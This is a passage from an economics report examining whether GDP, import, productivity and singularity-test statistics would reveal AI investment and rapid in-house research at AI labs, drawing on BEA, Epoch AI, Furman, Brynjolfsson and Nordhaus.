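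Technology companies' own spending plans are also much larger than Epoch AI's figure. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, gives these totals for 2026:

| Company | Planned capital spending, $ billion |
|---|---|
| Amazon | 220 |
| Alphabet (Google) | up to 205 |
| Microsoft | about 170 |
| Meta | up to 145 |
| SpaceX, which includes the AI lab xAI | up to 88 |
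| Total | up to 828 |

These companies build all over the world, while Epoch AI counts only investment in the United States. The companies' totals also include buildings and equipment unrelated to AI, as well as land, which GDP does not count as investment because it is not produced. At the end of 2025, servers and networking equipment made up only about a third of Amazon's property and equipment, because the company also owns a large delivery business. But Soto and colleagues point out that these companies increasingly lease data centres, so their capital spending may leave out a growing part of the build-up.

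### Why BEA subtracts imports

Most of the servers are imported, and buying an imported server leaves GDP unchanged. BEA's *Net Exports of Goods and Services* (2022) describes imports as a counter-entry that cancels the foreign production already included in consumption and investment. Subtracting imports does not mean that they reduced American production.

Imported AI equipment is subtracted from GDP as an import but also added as investment. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) found that these two contributions to American growth were about equal in size in the third quarter of 2026, so they roughly cancelled out. *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ, misreads the subtraction as a cost to the economy. It cites analysts who calculated that the imports took about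 1.5 percentage points off growth in that quarter, and concludes that AI investment is holding growth back.

Import figures record equipment arriving from abroad, which makes them a useful sign of a build-up and is also why they cancel out of GDP. Customs officials classify goods in detail, and Epoch AI found that growth in computer investment since mid-2023 has closely followed net imports under the two product codes that cover AI chips and their parts. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* cites research by Michael Waugh of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, who found that AI-related products made up 23% of American imports in 2025, up from 15% in 2023.

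However, gross imports overstate the amount of equipment because some chips enter the country twice. Suppose a company imports a chip for $40,000, sends it to Mexico for assembly and brings it back inside a $50,000 server. Gross imports are $90,000, but subtracting the $40,000 export gives the correct figure of $50,000.

Tariffs also affect the timing of imports. Carpinelli and colleagues report that imports of computers and related equipment rose at an annual rate of 236% in the first quarter of 2025, then at 47% and 24% in the next two quarters. Goldman Sachs analysts thought companies had bought early to avoid tariffs. The newspaper Kommersant similarly attributes the surge in the third quarter of 2026 to companies buying ahead of new tariffs due in December. A one-quarter jump in imports is therefore weak evidence that labs suddenly need more computing.

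### How much has AI investment added to growth?

Estimates of AI's contribution to growth range from almost all of it to very little. The highest well-known figure comes from the Harvard economist Jason Furman, who calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software was 4% of GDP in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92% of GDP growth. Without it, the economy would have grown at an annual rate of 0.1% (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*).

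GDP fell at an annual rate of 0.6% in the first quarter of 2025 and rose at 3.8% in the second, an average of 1.6%. Furman's 92% of that growth is therefore about 1.5 percentage points. The share was so large partly because total growth was weak. If the economy had grown at 3%, the same investment would have accounted for half of the growth.

Furman's calculation did not subtract imports. When Carpinelli and colleagues subtracted them, technology investment's contribution to growth in the first quarter of 2025 fell from more than 1 percentage point to almost 0.3. It was 0.6 points in the second quarter and 0.2 in the third. Over the nine months, technology investment contributed about a fifth of growth, and consumer spending contributed much more.

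Soto and colleagues found an even larger effect of imports in the last quarter of 2025. According to Axios, they estimated that AI-related investment added 0.75 percentage points to growth before counting imports, and that net imports subtracted 0.61, leaving 0.14. In the next quarter, net imports subtracted 0.45 points and AI still contributed 0.73.

| Estimate | Period | Contribution before imports, percentage points | After imports |
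|---|---|---|---|
| Furman | First half of 2025 | about 1.5 | not subtracted |
| Carpinelli and colleagues | First quarter of 2025 | more than 1 | almost 0.3 |
| Soto and colleagues | Last quarter of 2025 | 0.75 | 0.14 |
| Soto and colleagues | First quarter of 2026 | 1.18 | 0.73 |

The estimates also cover different kinds of investment. Furman counts information-processing equipment and software, as do Carpinelli and colleagues, while Soto and colleagues count computers, software, data-centre buildings and power facilities. None of these estimates includes R&D, the category in which BEA records most of a lab's research. Wells (2026) reports in *Will AI Investments Pay Off?* that researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis do include it. But they have to use a total that covers drug companies and carmakers as well as AI labs.

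Soto and colleagues subtract only part of net imports because households buy some imported computers. They estimate the investment share from the split between capital and consumer goods in trade as a whole. If the United States imported $1.2 trillion of capital goods and $0.8 trillion of consumer goods, they would count 60% of computer imports as investment. Very few households buy servers, so this method may subtract too little and make AI's net contribution look too large.

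Carpinelli and colleagues also measured value added in technology industries, which includes services sold from existing data centres as well as new investment. By this measure, technology contributed about 0.5 percentage points to growth in the first quarter of 2025 and 0.7 in the second, or about 40% of growth in the half-year. This probably overstates AI's share, because these industries do a lot of work unrelated to AI.

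These figures show where growth occurred, but not what would have happened without AI. Furman thought that without the boom, interest rates and electricity prices would have been lower, and growth elsewhere might have made up for about half of the growth lost. Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, describes a similar effect in construction, where businesses in some areas cannot find enough building workers and investment in structures other than data centres has fallen since the start of 2025.

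Goldman Sachs analysts estimated that AI had added $160 billion to "true GDP" since 2022, but that official figures captured only $45 billion of it, according to Lichtenberg's *AI has added $160 billion to ‘true GDP’ since 2022* (2025). That is about 0.3 percentage points of growth a year, compared with 0.1 in the official figures.

The analysts' explanation is that BEA treats much AI equipment as an intermediate input. That is correct for a laptop chip, because the laptop's price includes it, but would be wrong for a data-centre chip, which is itself a long-lasting asset. If a company imported $100 of chips to build its own servers, and BEA recorded the import but missed the investment, GDP would be $100 too low. Carpinelli and colleagues also consider this kind of misclassification possible but do not estimate its size.

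In an earlier note quoted on Slashdot, a technology news site, Goldman Sachs put the understatement at around $100 billion. It also found that foreign revenue and wider profit margins explained about half of the surge in companies' reported AI revenue, and argued that neither should raise real American GDP. The company that earns most from AI chips is an important exception, at least for foreign revenue.

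### The missing value of Nvidia's chips

Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, but other companies make them abroad. Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026) argues that American GDP leaves out most of the value Nvidia adds.

Suppose Nvidia sends a design to TSMC, a chip manufacturer in Taiwan, and pays $10,000 for each finished chip. It then sells the chip to a foreign server maker for $40,000. The server maker builds it into a server and charges an American data-centre owner $50,000. Nvidia has added $30,000 of value, while TSMC and the server maker have added $10,000 each.

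The $50,000 import includes $30,000 for work Nvidia did in the United States. BEA should therefore record a $30,000 export to offset that amount, but it records none.

| $ per chip | What BEA should record | What BEA records |
|---|---|---|
| Investment by the data-centre owner | +50,000 | +50,000 |
| Exports (Nvidia's value added) | +30,000 | 0 |
| Imports | −50,000 | −50,000 |
| Effect on GDP | +30,000 | 0 |

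If the server went to a data centre in France instead, there would be no American investment or import. GDP should still rise by $30,000, but BEA would still record none of the increase.

BEA counts the cost of designing the chip as R&D investment, but it misses the income that the design later earns. Epoch AI compares this to counting the construction of a furniture factory but leaving out the furniture.

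Nvidia's $30,000 does not fit into any of BEA's export categories. Figures for goods exports come from customs records, which leave out the chip because it is already abroad when Nvidia sells it. TSMC does not pay for the design, so there is no export of intellectual property. BEA's category for goods that American companies buy and resell abroad covers only goods that stay in the same condition, and Nvidia's chips are assembled and packaged between purchase and sale. Taiwan's statisticians correctly leave the value out of Taiwan's GDP, so it does not appear in any country's total.

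Most American companies that manufacture abroad do not cause this problem. Apple imports iPhones at the price it pays the factory and sells them to Americans for much more, and the difference enters GDP. When it sells phones abroad, its foreign subsidiaries usually send the profit back as a payment for intellectual property, which BEA records as an export.

### How large is the gap?

Epoch AI estimates that the missing value lowered measured GDP growth by about 0.3 percentage points over the year to August 2026. In a $31 trillion economy, that means the missing value grew by about $90 billion. If it stopped growing, measured GDP would still be too low, but its growth rate would be correct. If Nvidia's profits continued to grow exponentially, the understatement of GDP growth would reach almost 2 percentage points a year by the end of 2028.

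Adding the 0.3 points to the 0.14 points that Soto and colleagues found for late 2025 would roughly triple their estimate of AI's contribution. However, Epoch AI cannot observe the missing transactions and uses Nvidia's American operating income in their place. This figure could be too high, because some chips may enter the country at cost, without Nvidia's profit in the price, or too low, because it leaves out what Nvidia spends in the United States on coordinating production. The estimate for recent growth seems reasonable, but the projection for 2028 depends on Nvidia's profits growing as fast as they have during the boom.

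BEA told Epoch AI that it lacks the necessary data. Goods that never cross the American border do not appear in American customs documents, and BEA has no other source for what contractors buy or where the finished goods go. BEA also faced political resistance in 2014, when it considered counting such sales as exports, as international guidelines already called for. Critics objected that higher export figures for goods made overseas would interfere with efforts to promote manufacturing in the United States, and BEA decided against the change. The guidelines published in 2025 are more explicit, but BEA may again take years to adopt them.

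Nobody could have discovered the Nvidia gap by comparing GDP with GDI. Statisticians calculate GDI from wages, profits and taxes, so it includes Nvidia's contribution and should in theory exceed GDP by the missing amount. But it was 0.9% lower than GDP in the first quarter of 2026, because GDI has errors of its own, such as income that people do not report to the tax authorities.

Ordinary revisions can also be larger than the gap. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) raised GDP growth for the quarter from 3.4% to 4.3%. That change of 0.9 percentage points is three times Epoch AI's estimate of the gap. GDI grew by 4.4% in the same quarter.

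GDI helps with Nvidia because the company sells its chips and has to report the profit. It would not help with Lab B, which has no sales and so would earn no extra profit from better research. Correcting the Nvidia gap would better measure what the chips are worth to Nvidia, but it would not show what labs do with them.

### Would the figures reveal what labs do with the chips?

Investment and import figures reveal a build-up of computing capacity. Computing infrastructure more than doubled as a share of GDP within about three years, and economists noticed it in official data even though the data have no category for AI. If Lab B bought $50 billion of servers in a year, it would add about 12% to American investment in computers, which Epoch AI puts at roughly $400 billion a year. But *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that this investment was already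 growing at an annual rate of 37.4% in the third quarter of 2026. Statisticians would have no reason to suspect that one lab was behind part of the increase.

OpenAI and Anthropic have rented much of their computing from cloud companies, so the servers they use often appear as investment by companies such as Amazon and Microsoft rather than by the labs. Some of these servers are outside the United States. Carpinelli and colleagues cite estimates that only about half of the world's data-centre capacity is in the country, and an American lab that rents computing abroad adds nothing to American investment in servers.

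Rising prices make capacity harder to judge from spending. Baker reports that prices for computers and related equipment, which had been falling, rose at an annual rate of 13.1% in the third quarter of 2026. Spending as a share of GDP can therefore rise without any increase in the number of servers. Chip counts and power-use figures avoid this problem.

If a cloud company installs 1,000 racks at $4.5 million each, it invests $4.5 billion, whether the racks will serve customers or researchers.

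The racks do affect GDP once they are running. Carpinelli and colleagues found that cloud companies charged between $6.6 million and $10.1 million a year for a comparable rack. At $8 million per rack, a lab would pay $8 billion a year for all 1,000.

- If the lab uses the racks for its own research, the $8 billion becomes part of R&D investment.
- If it uses them for a chatbot that households pay for, the cost is part of the subscription price, which counts as consumption.
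- If its customers are American businesses, the service is usually an intermediate input.

In principle, then, a lab that switched its racks from serving customers to research would move spending into R&D. Carpinelli and colleagues say this requires the company to record the spending as R&D in its own accounts. Even then, BEA would publish it only as part of the total for all industries.

The switch itself would not affect imports or investment in servers, because nobody would have bought anything. It might reduce exports if the lab had been serving foreign customers. American exports of computer services, which include cloud computing, were running at $82 billion a year in the third quarter of 2025. If a lab withdrew $1 billion of services from customers abroad, exports in this category would fall by about 1.2%. These exports had grown by 11% over the previous year, so the fall would look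 like a slightly weaker year for cloud companies.

Better algorithms would have no direct effect on any of these figures. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency roughly triples each year, close to the rate that Korinek and McKelvey assume. At that rate, after a year the 1,000 racks could do work that would have taken 3,000 when they were new. Getting the same increase by buying another 2,000 racks would have added $9 billion to investment.

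Faster progress might later raise or lower investment. A lab that needs less computing for each experiment could buy fewer chips, or it could run many more experiments and buy more. The investment figures would reflect the lab's demand for hardware, which also depends on its customers, its funding and how many chips are available.

Statisticians could compare the growth of computing capacity with sales of AI services. If data centres were full and sales accounted for only part of their use, labs might be using the rest themselves. Carpinelli and colleagues found that existing data centres were broadly at full capacity. But unsold computing includes final training runs and experiments planned by people, as well as AI agents doing research. Separating these uses would require data on how labs divide their computing, which investment and trade figures do not include.

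## Would productivity statistics show it, and when?

Better algorithms let a lab get more research out of the same staff and chips, which is a gain in total factor productivity (TFP). Statisticians value in-house research at roughly what it cost, so they would not record the extra research as output, and official TFP growth would not include the gain.

Statisticians value government output at cost too, so general government has zero TFP growth by definition (Samuels, Santiago Calderón and Garner, 2026, *The Impact of Capitalizing Data on Productivity Growth in the U.S.*). Measured TFP growth for in-house research is only slightly higher, because BEA's price index for research assumes a productivity gain of about 1% a year.

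Labour productivity, or output per worker, can rise for reasons unrelated to what the research achieves. In the earlier example, the $10 billion lab employs 6,000 researchers. If it owns its chips, its value added is $10 billion, or about $1.7 million per researcher. If it then dismisses half of them, value added falls to $8.5 billion, but value added per researcher rises 70%, to about $2.8 million. A lab that rents its chips has value added equal to its wage bill, so the same dismissals would leave its value added per researcher unchanged at $500,000.

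### Assets that nobody records

Productivity figures can also be wrong because companies build assets that statisticians do not count. *Intangible Capital and U.S. Economic Growth* (Corrado, Hulten and Sichel, 2009) treats any spending that sacrifices current consumption to raise future consumption as investment. It divides companies' intangible capital into computerised information (software and databases), innovative property (such as research results and designs) and economic competencies (such as brands, staff training and ways of organising a company). The American accounts now count software and R&D as investment but still leave out training and reorganisation.

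*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) examines how such omissions affect productivity figures when a major new technology arrives. While companies reorganised around electricity or computers and retrained their staff, they produced less to sell, and statisticians did not record the new skills and processes they were building. When these later raised sales, statisticians credited the increase to productivity because they had never recorded the assets behind it.

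Suppose a company uses $100 million of labour and equipment a year to make $100 million of goods. For two years it diverts a tenth of these resources to reorganising itself around AI. The new processes then bring in an extra $6 million a year for four years before becoming obsolete, an annual return of about 6%.

| Year | Goods sold, $ million | New processes built, $ million | Measured productivity | True productivity |
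|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1–2 | 90 | 10 a year | 90 | 100 |
| 3–6 | 106 | 0 | 106 | 100 |
| 7 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

True productivity stays constant because the new processes count as output while the company builds them and as an input while it uses them. Measured productivity dips below that level and then rises above it, which gives the curve its J shape.

For a whole economy, Brynjolfsson and colleagues derive this equation for the error in TFP growth:

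g\*(TFP) − g(TFP) = Σⱼ (λⱼ/zⱼ − 1) × (zⱼIⱼ/Y) × (g(Iⱼ) − g(K))

- g\*(TFP) is true TFP growth, and g(TFP) is measured TFP growth.
- j is a type of asset, such as software, and Σⱼ adds up the errors for all types.
- λⱼ/zⱼ is the total value that comes with each dollar of recorded investment, including the unrecorded assets.
- zⱼIⱼ/Y is recorded investment in the asset as a share of output.
- g(Iⱼ) is the growth of that investment, and g(K) is the growth of the capital stock.

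Suppose recorded AI investment is 2% of output, and each dollar of it comes with $2 of unrecorded training and reorganisation, so λ/z is 3. If this investment grows by 30% a year and the capital stock by 3%, measured TFP growth is too low by 2 × 0.02 × 0.27, or about 1.1 percentage points. If the investment later shrinks by 10% a year, measured growth is too high by about 0.5 points. Once investment and capital grow at the same rate, the error disappears, even if companies still build many unrecorded assets.

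Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate λ/z for research by comparing companies' stock-market values with their recorded assets. Each dollar of accumulated R&D was associated with $2 to $3 of market value. For software and computers, they lacked company-level data, so they used an earlier estimate of about $12. These estimates assume that investors priced the companies correctly, and the R&D estimate varied a lot from year to year.

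In the published version, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) estimate that TFP at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official figure because of unrecorded assets that came with software and computers. R&D had almost no net effect because companies had increased their research spending steadily for decades. For software, the underestimate began in the 1990s and was still growing in 2017, so the upswing can take a long time to arrive. In the revised abstract of their working paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe the effect of AI as small but growing.

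### A J-curve without the dip

BEA already counts a lab's research spending as investment, unlike spending on the reorganisation in the example. Suppose a lab moves $1 billion of staff and computing from serving customers to research. Measured output falls only by the profit the lab would have made on the lost sales, because the research is counted at cost. Measured output leaves out any value the research has beyond its cost. For the lab that spends $10 billion on research worth $60 billion to a rival, that omitted value is $50 billion, and λ/z is 6.

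Measured productivity at such a lab would stay roughly flat during an acceleration, then rise when customers started to buy products based on the research. Some of that increase would reflect discoveries made years earlier, so the statistics would show the acceleration late and might exaggerate it.

The table shows how many percentage points measured TFP growth would fall short by in a $30 trillion economy whose capital stock grows 3% a year. The spending figures are for the year before the change.

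| What changes in one year | Labs spend $10 billion | Labs spend $100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Spending doubles, and research is worth twice its cost | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Spending doubles, and research is worth three times its cost | 0.06 | 0.65 |
| Spending stays the same, but research goes from twice to six times its cost in value | 0.13 | 1.3 |

The $100 billion column is closer to the industry's present size, based on Korinek and McKelvey's rough estimate of spending on research computing in 2025. If research spending had doubled from $100 billion that year and been worth two to three times its cost, true TFP growth would have been between about 1.1% and 1.5%, instead of the 0.8% that BLS recorded. Economists would have seen an ordinary year rather than a dip in growth.

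The last row describes the kind of progress that in-house use could bring. The equation would miss it because Brynjolfsson and colleagues hold λ/z fixed for each type of asset when they describe how the error changes over time. If a lab keeps its budget flat, its recorded investment doesn't grow, so the equation would show a tiny overstatement of productivity growth even if the value of the lab's research had tripled. The figures in the last row assume that λ/z rises from 2 to 6, but nobody knows its correct value for research that a lab keeps to itself.

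Another problem arises when the lab uses its discoveries only to make more discoveries. Statisticians then miss both an input (the better model) and an output (the extra research), and the two errors partly cancel. Brynjolfsson and colleagues write that in the extreme case where companies use intangible assets mainly to produce more of them, "the productivity measurement apparatus starts to lose its value". This case describes Lab B quite closely, though they treat it as a curiosity.

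Recording more assets would not necessarily help productivity statistics show AI progress. Counting companies' own data as an asset, valued at cost, would have slightly raised American GDP growth between 2002 and 2024. But Samuels and colleagues found that it would have lowered TFP growth by about 0.02 percentage points a year, from 0.63% to 0.61%. Data added more to measured inputs than to measured output, so some growth previously attributed to productivity was attributed to capital instead. Computer systems design and publishing, which includes software, were among the industries with the largest downward revisions. If statisticians recorded a lab's models in the same way, they might well attribute some of its progress to capital, and they would still value that capital at cost.

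### What the productivity figures show so far

BEA and BLS jointly publish accounts that divide growth among labour, different kinds of capital and TFP. The latest edition, described by BEA (2026), runs to 2024. It uses 2021 as the dividing line because AI became widely known in 2022.

| Contribution to annual growth, percentage points | 1997–2021 | 2021–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | 0.51 | 1.13 |
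| R&D capital | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Software capital | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| Computer hardware | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Other capital | 0.68 | 0.38 |
| TFP | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Total growth | 2.28 | 2.68 |

The economy grew faster after 2021 because employers used more labour, while TFP growth slowed slightly. The contribution of R&D capital to growth doubled. The labs' in-house research would appear in that contribution, but the figure covers every company's research and reflects what they spent on it.

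Census Bureau surveys put 11 industries in the top quarter for AI use, and nine of them had faster TFP growth than the economy as a whole from 2021 to 2024. BEA does not claim that AI caused the faster growth. Several of these industries, such as computer systems design, also had above-average TFP growth before 2021, and the result for real estate may come from inconsistent housing data.

A related BEA study, Highfill and Samuels's *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices* (2026), compared 61 private industries before and after the start of 2022. To control for earlier differences between industries, it projected each industry's earlier trend forward and tested whether AI-intensive industries departed from their trends more than others did. Output prices in AI-intensive industries grew about 2 percentage points a year more slowly than the comparison implied, and labour's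 share of their costs fell faster. AI may have slowed price growth by cutting costs, but unusual inflation in energy, food and many goods in 2022 and 2023 may instead have raised prices more in industries that used little AI. The difference in price growth is also suspiciously large for a period when most companies had only just begun to use generative AI.

Economists disagree about more recent data. Imas's *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* concluded in March 2026 that AI's gains had begun to appear in the national figures after a large upward revision. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that labour productivity in that sector has grown much faster than usual since generative AI arrived, and much faster than in the whole economy. The sector includes software publishers and data-processing companies, so it is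 a natural place to look for early effects.

Federal Reserve staff are more doubtful. In a review published in November 2026, Carollo and colleagues accept that American productivity growth has risen in recent years but attribute most of the pickup to factors that predate the spread of generative AI. They completed most of their analysis in June, so it does not account for later data.

*America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, raises a different doubt. Annual growth in labour input through 2025 was about 1.3 percentage points lower than in 2013–2019, while output growth hardly changed. New technology that replaced workers could explain this, but companies would normally have to invest more to install it, and growth in capital input fell too. CSIS notes that technology could still be the explanation if statisticians were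 badly mismeasuring intangible capital. The J-curve predicts such mismeasurement, but an unmeasured asset can explain almost any gap in the data, so the claim needs separate evidence.

Fortune (2026) describes the same argument among Wall Street economists, some of whom ask whether the J-curve's upswing has begun. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, sees no sign of it and says that AI is "everywhere except in the incoming macroeconomic data".

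Surveys suggest why the national effect might still be small. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed executives at American companies and found that AI use was widespread but shallow. The executives reported that AI raised productivity, but the measured gains were smaller than those they perceived. Most of the gains came from new products and higher demand, and less came from cutting costs.

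Gains at one stage of production can also disappear before they reach the final product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). Productivity statistics count what companies sell, so they are closer to releases and downloads than to coding activity. Some of the extra code may be an investment that will raise output later, as in the J-curve, and some may be of little use.

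A lab's own research could have the same problem. If agents write nearly three times as much code but people still have to choose experiments and wait for results, research might speed up by much less. Flat productivity figures would then be partly accurate, but only by coincidence.

Nearly all of this evidence concerns companies that buy AI or build it into their products. *AI and the rise of software investment* (Maharaj, Forshay and Janocha Redmond, 2026) explains that BLS captures AI only implicitly, through its measure of the software businesses use. The productivity figures can therefore help settle whether AI has begun to change the wider economy, but not whether the labs' own research has sped up.

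### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), the economist William Nordhaus proposes a set of statistical tests for a much larger change, in which improvements in computing eventually make economic growth accelerate without limit. He uses 20% growth a year as the threshold for this singularity.

His model has two inputs, labour and information capital, which includes computers and software. The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one can replace the other. If it is below 1, scarce labour eventually limits output, however good computers become. If it is above 1, producers rely increasingly on information capital as it improves, and some of the extra output is invested in more information capital, so growth keeps rising. In a simulation with an elasticity of 1.25 and information capital that improves by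 10% a year, growth becomes explosive after about 70 years.

Nordhaus derived six tests from this account and applied them to American data, mostly up to about 2014. The right-hand column covers the case of a lab that makes rapid progress in-house and sells nothing new.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Nordhaus's result | Effect of rapid progress inside a lab |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution above 1 | Unclear, close to 1 | None that the data could show |
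| Faster productivity growth | No | Almost none, because statisticians value the research at cost |
| Rising share of income going to capital | Yes, but slowly | Tiny, and only if the lab replaces staff with chips |
| Capital growing ever faster than output | No | None from better algorithms, some from buying chips |
| Rising share of information capital | Yes, but slowly | Some from higher spending, none from better algorithms |
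| Faster productivity growth outside the technology industries | No | None until other industries use the results |

Nordhaus projected the trends forward for the two tests with positive results. Capital's share of income had risen by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000. In his simulation, growth passes 20% when that share reaches 80%, which would happen in about 2100 if the trend continued. Information capital would take more than a century to become dominant. He concluded that the singularity was not near.

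A single lab would barely change capital's share of national income. If the $10 billion lab replaced all its researchers with $3 billion of its own chips, $3 billion of income would move from labour to capital. That is 0.01% of a $30 trillion economy, or about a fiftieth of the normal yearly rise in capital's share.

The last test in the table is the most promising for AI that statisticians mismeasure. Nordhaus reasoned that if computers were improving faster than the figures showed, the industries that used them would produce more from the same recorded inputs, so their TFP growth would reveal the missing improvement. The test could therefore work well for the AI that Lab A sells, even if the price index is faulty. But Lab B has no customers in other industries, so the test would not detect its improvements.

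The later journal version, Nordhaus (2021), has a slightly different list of tests. According to *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a summary on an effective altruism forum, it adds tests of whether capital goods are becoming very cheap and whether wages are growing faster. Capital goods were not getting cheaper quickly enough, and wage growth was slowing. The recent rise in computer prices suggests that capital prices could even rise while labs expand, which would move that test in the wrong direction.

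More recent figures would not change most of the results. TFP growth of 0.60% a year from 2021 to 2024 still shows no acceleration. The growing contributions of software and R&D capital fit Nordhaus's model, while the shrinking contribution of computer hardware does not. But his model does not require productivity growth to rise immediately, and these figures end before labs began to use agents heavily in their own research.

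One reply to the forum summary objects that Nordhaus relies on fairly little short-term data and on strong assumptions about how technology would change the economy. *Failed Singularity Model*, a blog post about the paper, points out that growth accelerates in his simulation even though the rate of innovation never changes. With in-house use, innovation could speed up first, and the capital share and other economic ratios could change only later. Projecting those ratios forward from past trends would then give a date that was much too late.

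Even after a lab releases its work, the figures needed for these tests take time to arrive. BEA and BLS published their industry accounts for 2024 in April 2026. If a lab made a breakthrough in-house in early 2027 and released the resulting model a year later, other industries could begin to benefit in 2028. BLS would publish national TFP for 2028 in early 2029, but on the present timetable the industry accounts for that year would not appear until about April 2030, three years after the breakthrough.

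## What did earlier disputes over free digital goods and missing growth establish?

Economists have argued before about whether official statistics were missing a technology boom. American labour productivity grew by 2.8% a year from 1995 to 2004 but by only 1.3% a year from 2005 to 2015. Smartphones, social networks and online video spread during the slow period, so some economists suspected that rapid growth had continued and statisticians had failed to record it. People might have been benefiting more from products that cost them little or nothing, or price indexes might have missed improvements in quality.

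### The missing $2.7 trillion

Chad Syverson, who also worked on the J-curve, calculated how much output the statistics would have to be missing to explain the productivity slowdown. In *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown* (2016), he reports that productivity growth across the whole economy fell by about 0.32 percentage points a quarter after 2004. Over 43 quarters, that compounds to about 15% of GDP (1.00324⁴³ ≈ 1.15), or $2.7 trillion a year by 2015. In the published version, Syverson (2017), the figure is $3 trillion or more.

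Syverson tested in four ways whether mismeasurement explained the productivity slowdown. If it explained the whole slowdown, the average American in 2015 would have received $8,400 a year in benefits that did not exist in 2004 and that GDP left out.

He began by comparing countries. Productivity growth slowed in 29 of the 30 countries with suitable data (all but Spain), from an average of 2.58% a year to 1.38%. If the statistics were missing growth from digital products, the countries that used those products most should have had the largest apparent slowdowns. But the size of the slowdown was unrelated to the share of households with broadband. Its link to the size of a country's digital industries was weak, not statistically significant, and due mostly to Ireland.

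Syverson then looked at estimates of consumer surplus, the difference between the most people would pay for something and what they actually pay. He took four estimates based on demand for broadband and projected them to 2015, which gave values from $17 billion to $132 billion. Even the highest was less than 5% of the missing output.

A method that also counts the value of people's time gave a much larger figure. Syverson assumed the average person had 10.8 hours of leisure a day, worth $21.90 an hour, or about $86,300 a year. Adding $42,100 of disposable income brought the total to $128,400. Earlier research had valued the internet at up to 3% of this total, or about $3,850 per person. For the 80% of Americans with broadband at home, that came to $990 billion. Subtracting the equivalent figure for 2004 left $842 billion of new benefits, still less than a third of the missing output.

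The missing output was also implausibly large for the industries that supposedly produced it. Real value added in digital industries, which Syverson defined broadly, grew by about $545 billion between 2004 and 2015. To explain the whole slowdown, these industries would have had to create another $2.7 trillion of unrecorded value, and their output per worker would have had to rise by 363% in 11 years.

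His last test compared GDP with GDI. If companies were paying workers to make products and then giving them away, GDI would include the wages, but GDP would leave out the products. GDI did exceed GDP, by an average of 0.4% of GDP a year from 2005 to 2014. However, the gap had opened in 1998, when measured productivity was growing quickly, and the growth in income went to profits rather than wages.

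Syverson did not consider any one of these tests conclusive. The comparison between countries is probably the hardest to dismiss, because it does not depend on an estimate of the internet's value.

### A real error that had not grown enough

In *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?*, Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf (2016) corrected the official figures using price indexes for computers, communications equipment and software that fell faster than the official ones. They also added assets missing from the accounts, such as staff training and reorganisation.

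| Business-sector labour productivity | Growth, 1995–2004 (% a year) | Growth, 2004–2014 (% a year) | Slowdown (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 3.26 | 1.44 | 1.82 |
| Corrected | 3.75 | 1.62 | 2.13 |

The corrections raised growth in both periods, but they raised it more in the earlier period, so the slowdown became larger. This happened even though some of the official price indexes had become less accurate. From 2004 to 2014, official computer prices fell by 6.6% a year, while the alternative index fell by 18.6%. But much of the production had moved abroad. Computers and communications equipment fell from 2.9% of American business value added in the late 1990s to 0.5% in 2014, so a larger error in their prices had less effect on GDP.

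Correcting the value of an asset has a more complicated effect on TFP, because the asset is first an output and later an input. For an economy without trade that is growing steadily, Byrne and colleagues give this formula:

Change in TFP growth = (s_I − s_K) × q

Here q is the investment growth that statisticians miss, s_I is investment's share of output, and s_K is capital's share of income. Suppose q is 2 percentage points a year, s_I is 20%, and s_K is 35%. Correcting the error raises measured output growth by 0.4 points and capital's contribution to it by 0.7 points, so measured TFP growth falls by 0.3 points.

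The immediate effect is the opposite, because investment rises before the capital stock builds up. If a lab's research suddenly accelerated and statisticians valued it correctly, TFP growth would therefore rise at first.

### What is a free chatbot worth?

The debate about free services has since moved on to AI. Coyle and Poquiz report that about 15.5 million of ChatGPT's estimated 400 million weekly users subscribed to its standard paid service in May 2025. They mention that statisticians could value the free use at the cost of providing it, at the price of the paid version, or through experiments in which people choose between the service and money.

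Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and other economists have used choice experiments to develop GDP-B, a measure that adds the benefits of new and free goods to GDP. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) used the same approach to estimate how much money American adults would need in exchange for giving up AI chatbots for a month. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab tracks such valuations on a web page, also titled *What is generative AI worth?*, which includes data from a further survey in July 2026. The page explains that this amount equals consumer surplus because people who give up a service also stop paying for it, so their answers already account for any subscription.

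| American adults who use AI chatbots | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment needed for a month without them | $98 | $124.50 |
| Median payment needed | $3.40 | $11.40 |
| Number of users | 98 million | 115 million |
| Consumer surplus at an annual rate | $116 billion | $172 billion |

The total for March 2026 is the average monthly payment multiplied by 12 and by 115 million users. It depends heavily on a minority of people who value chatbots very highly. If every user had needed only the median payment, the total would have been about $16 billion.

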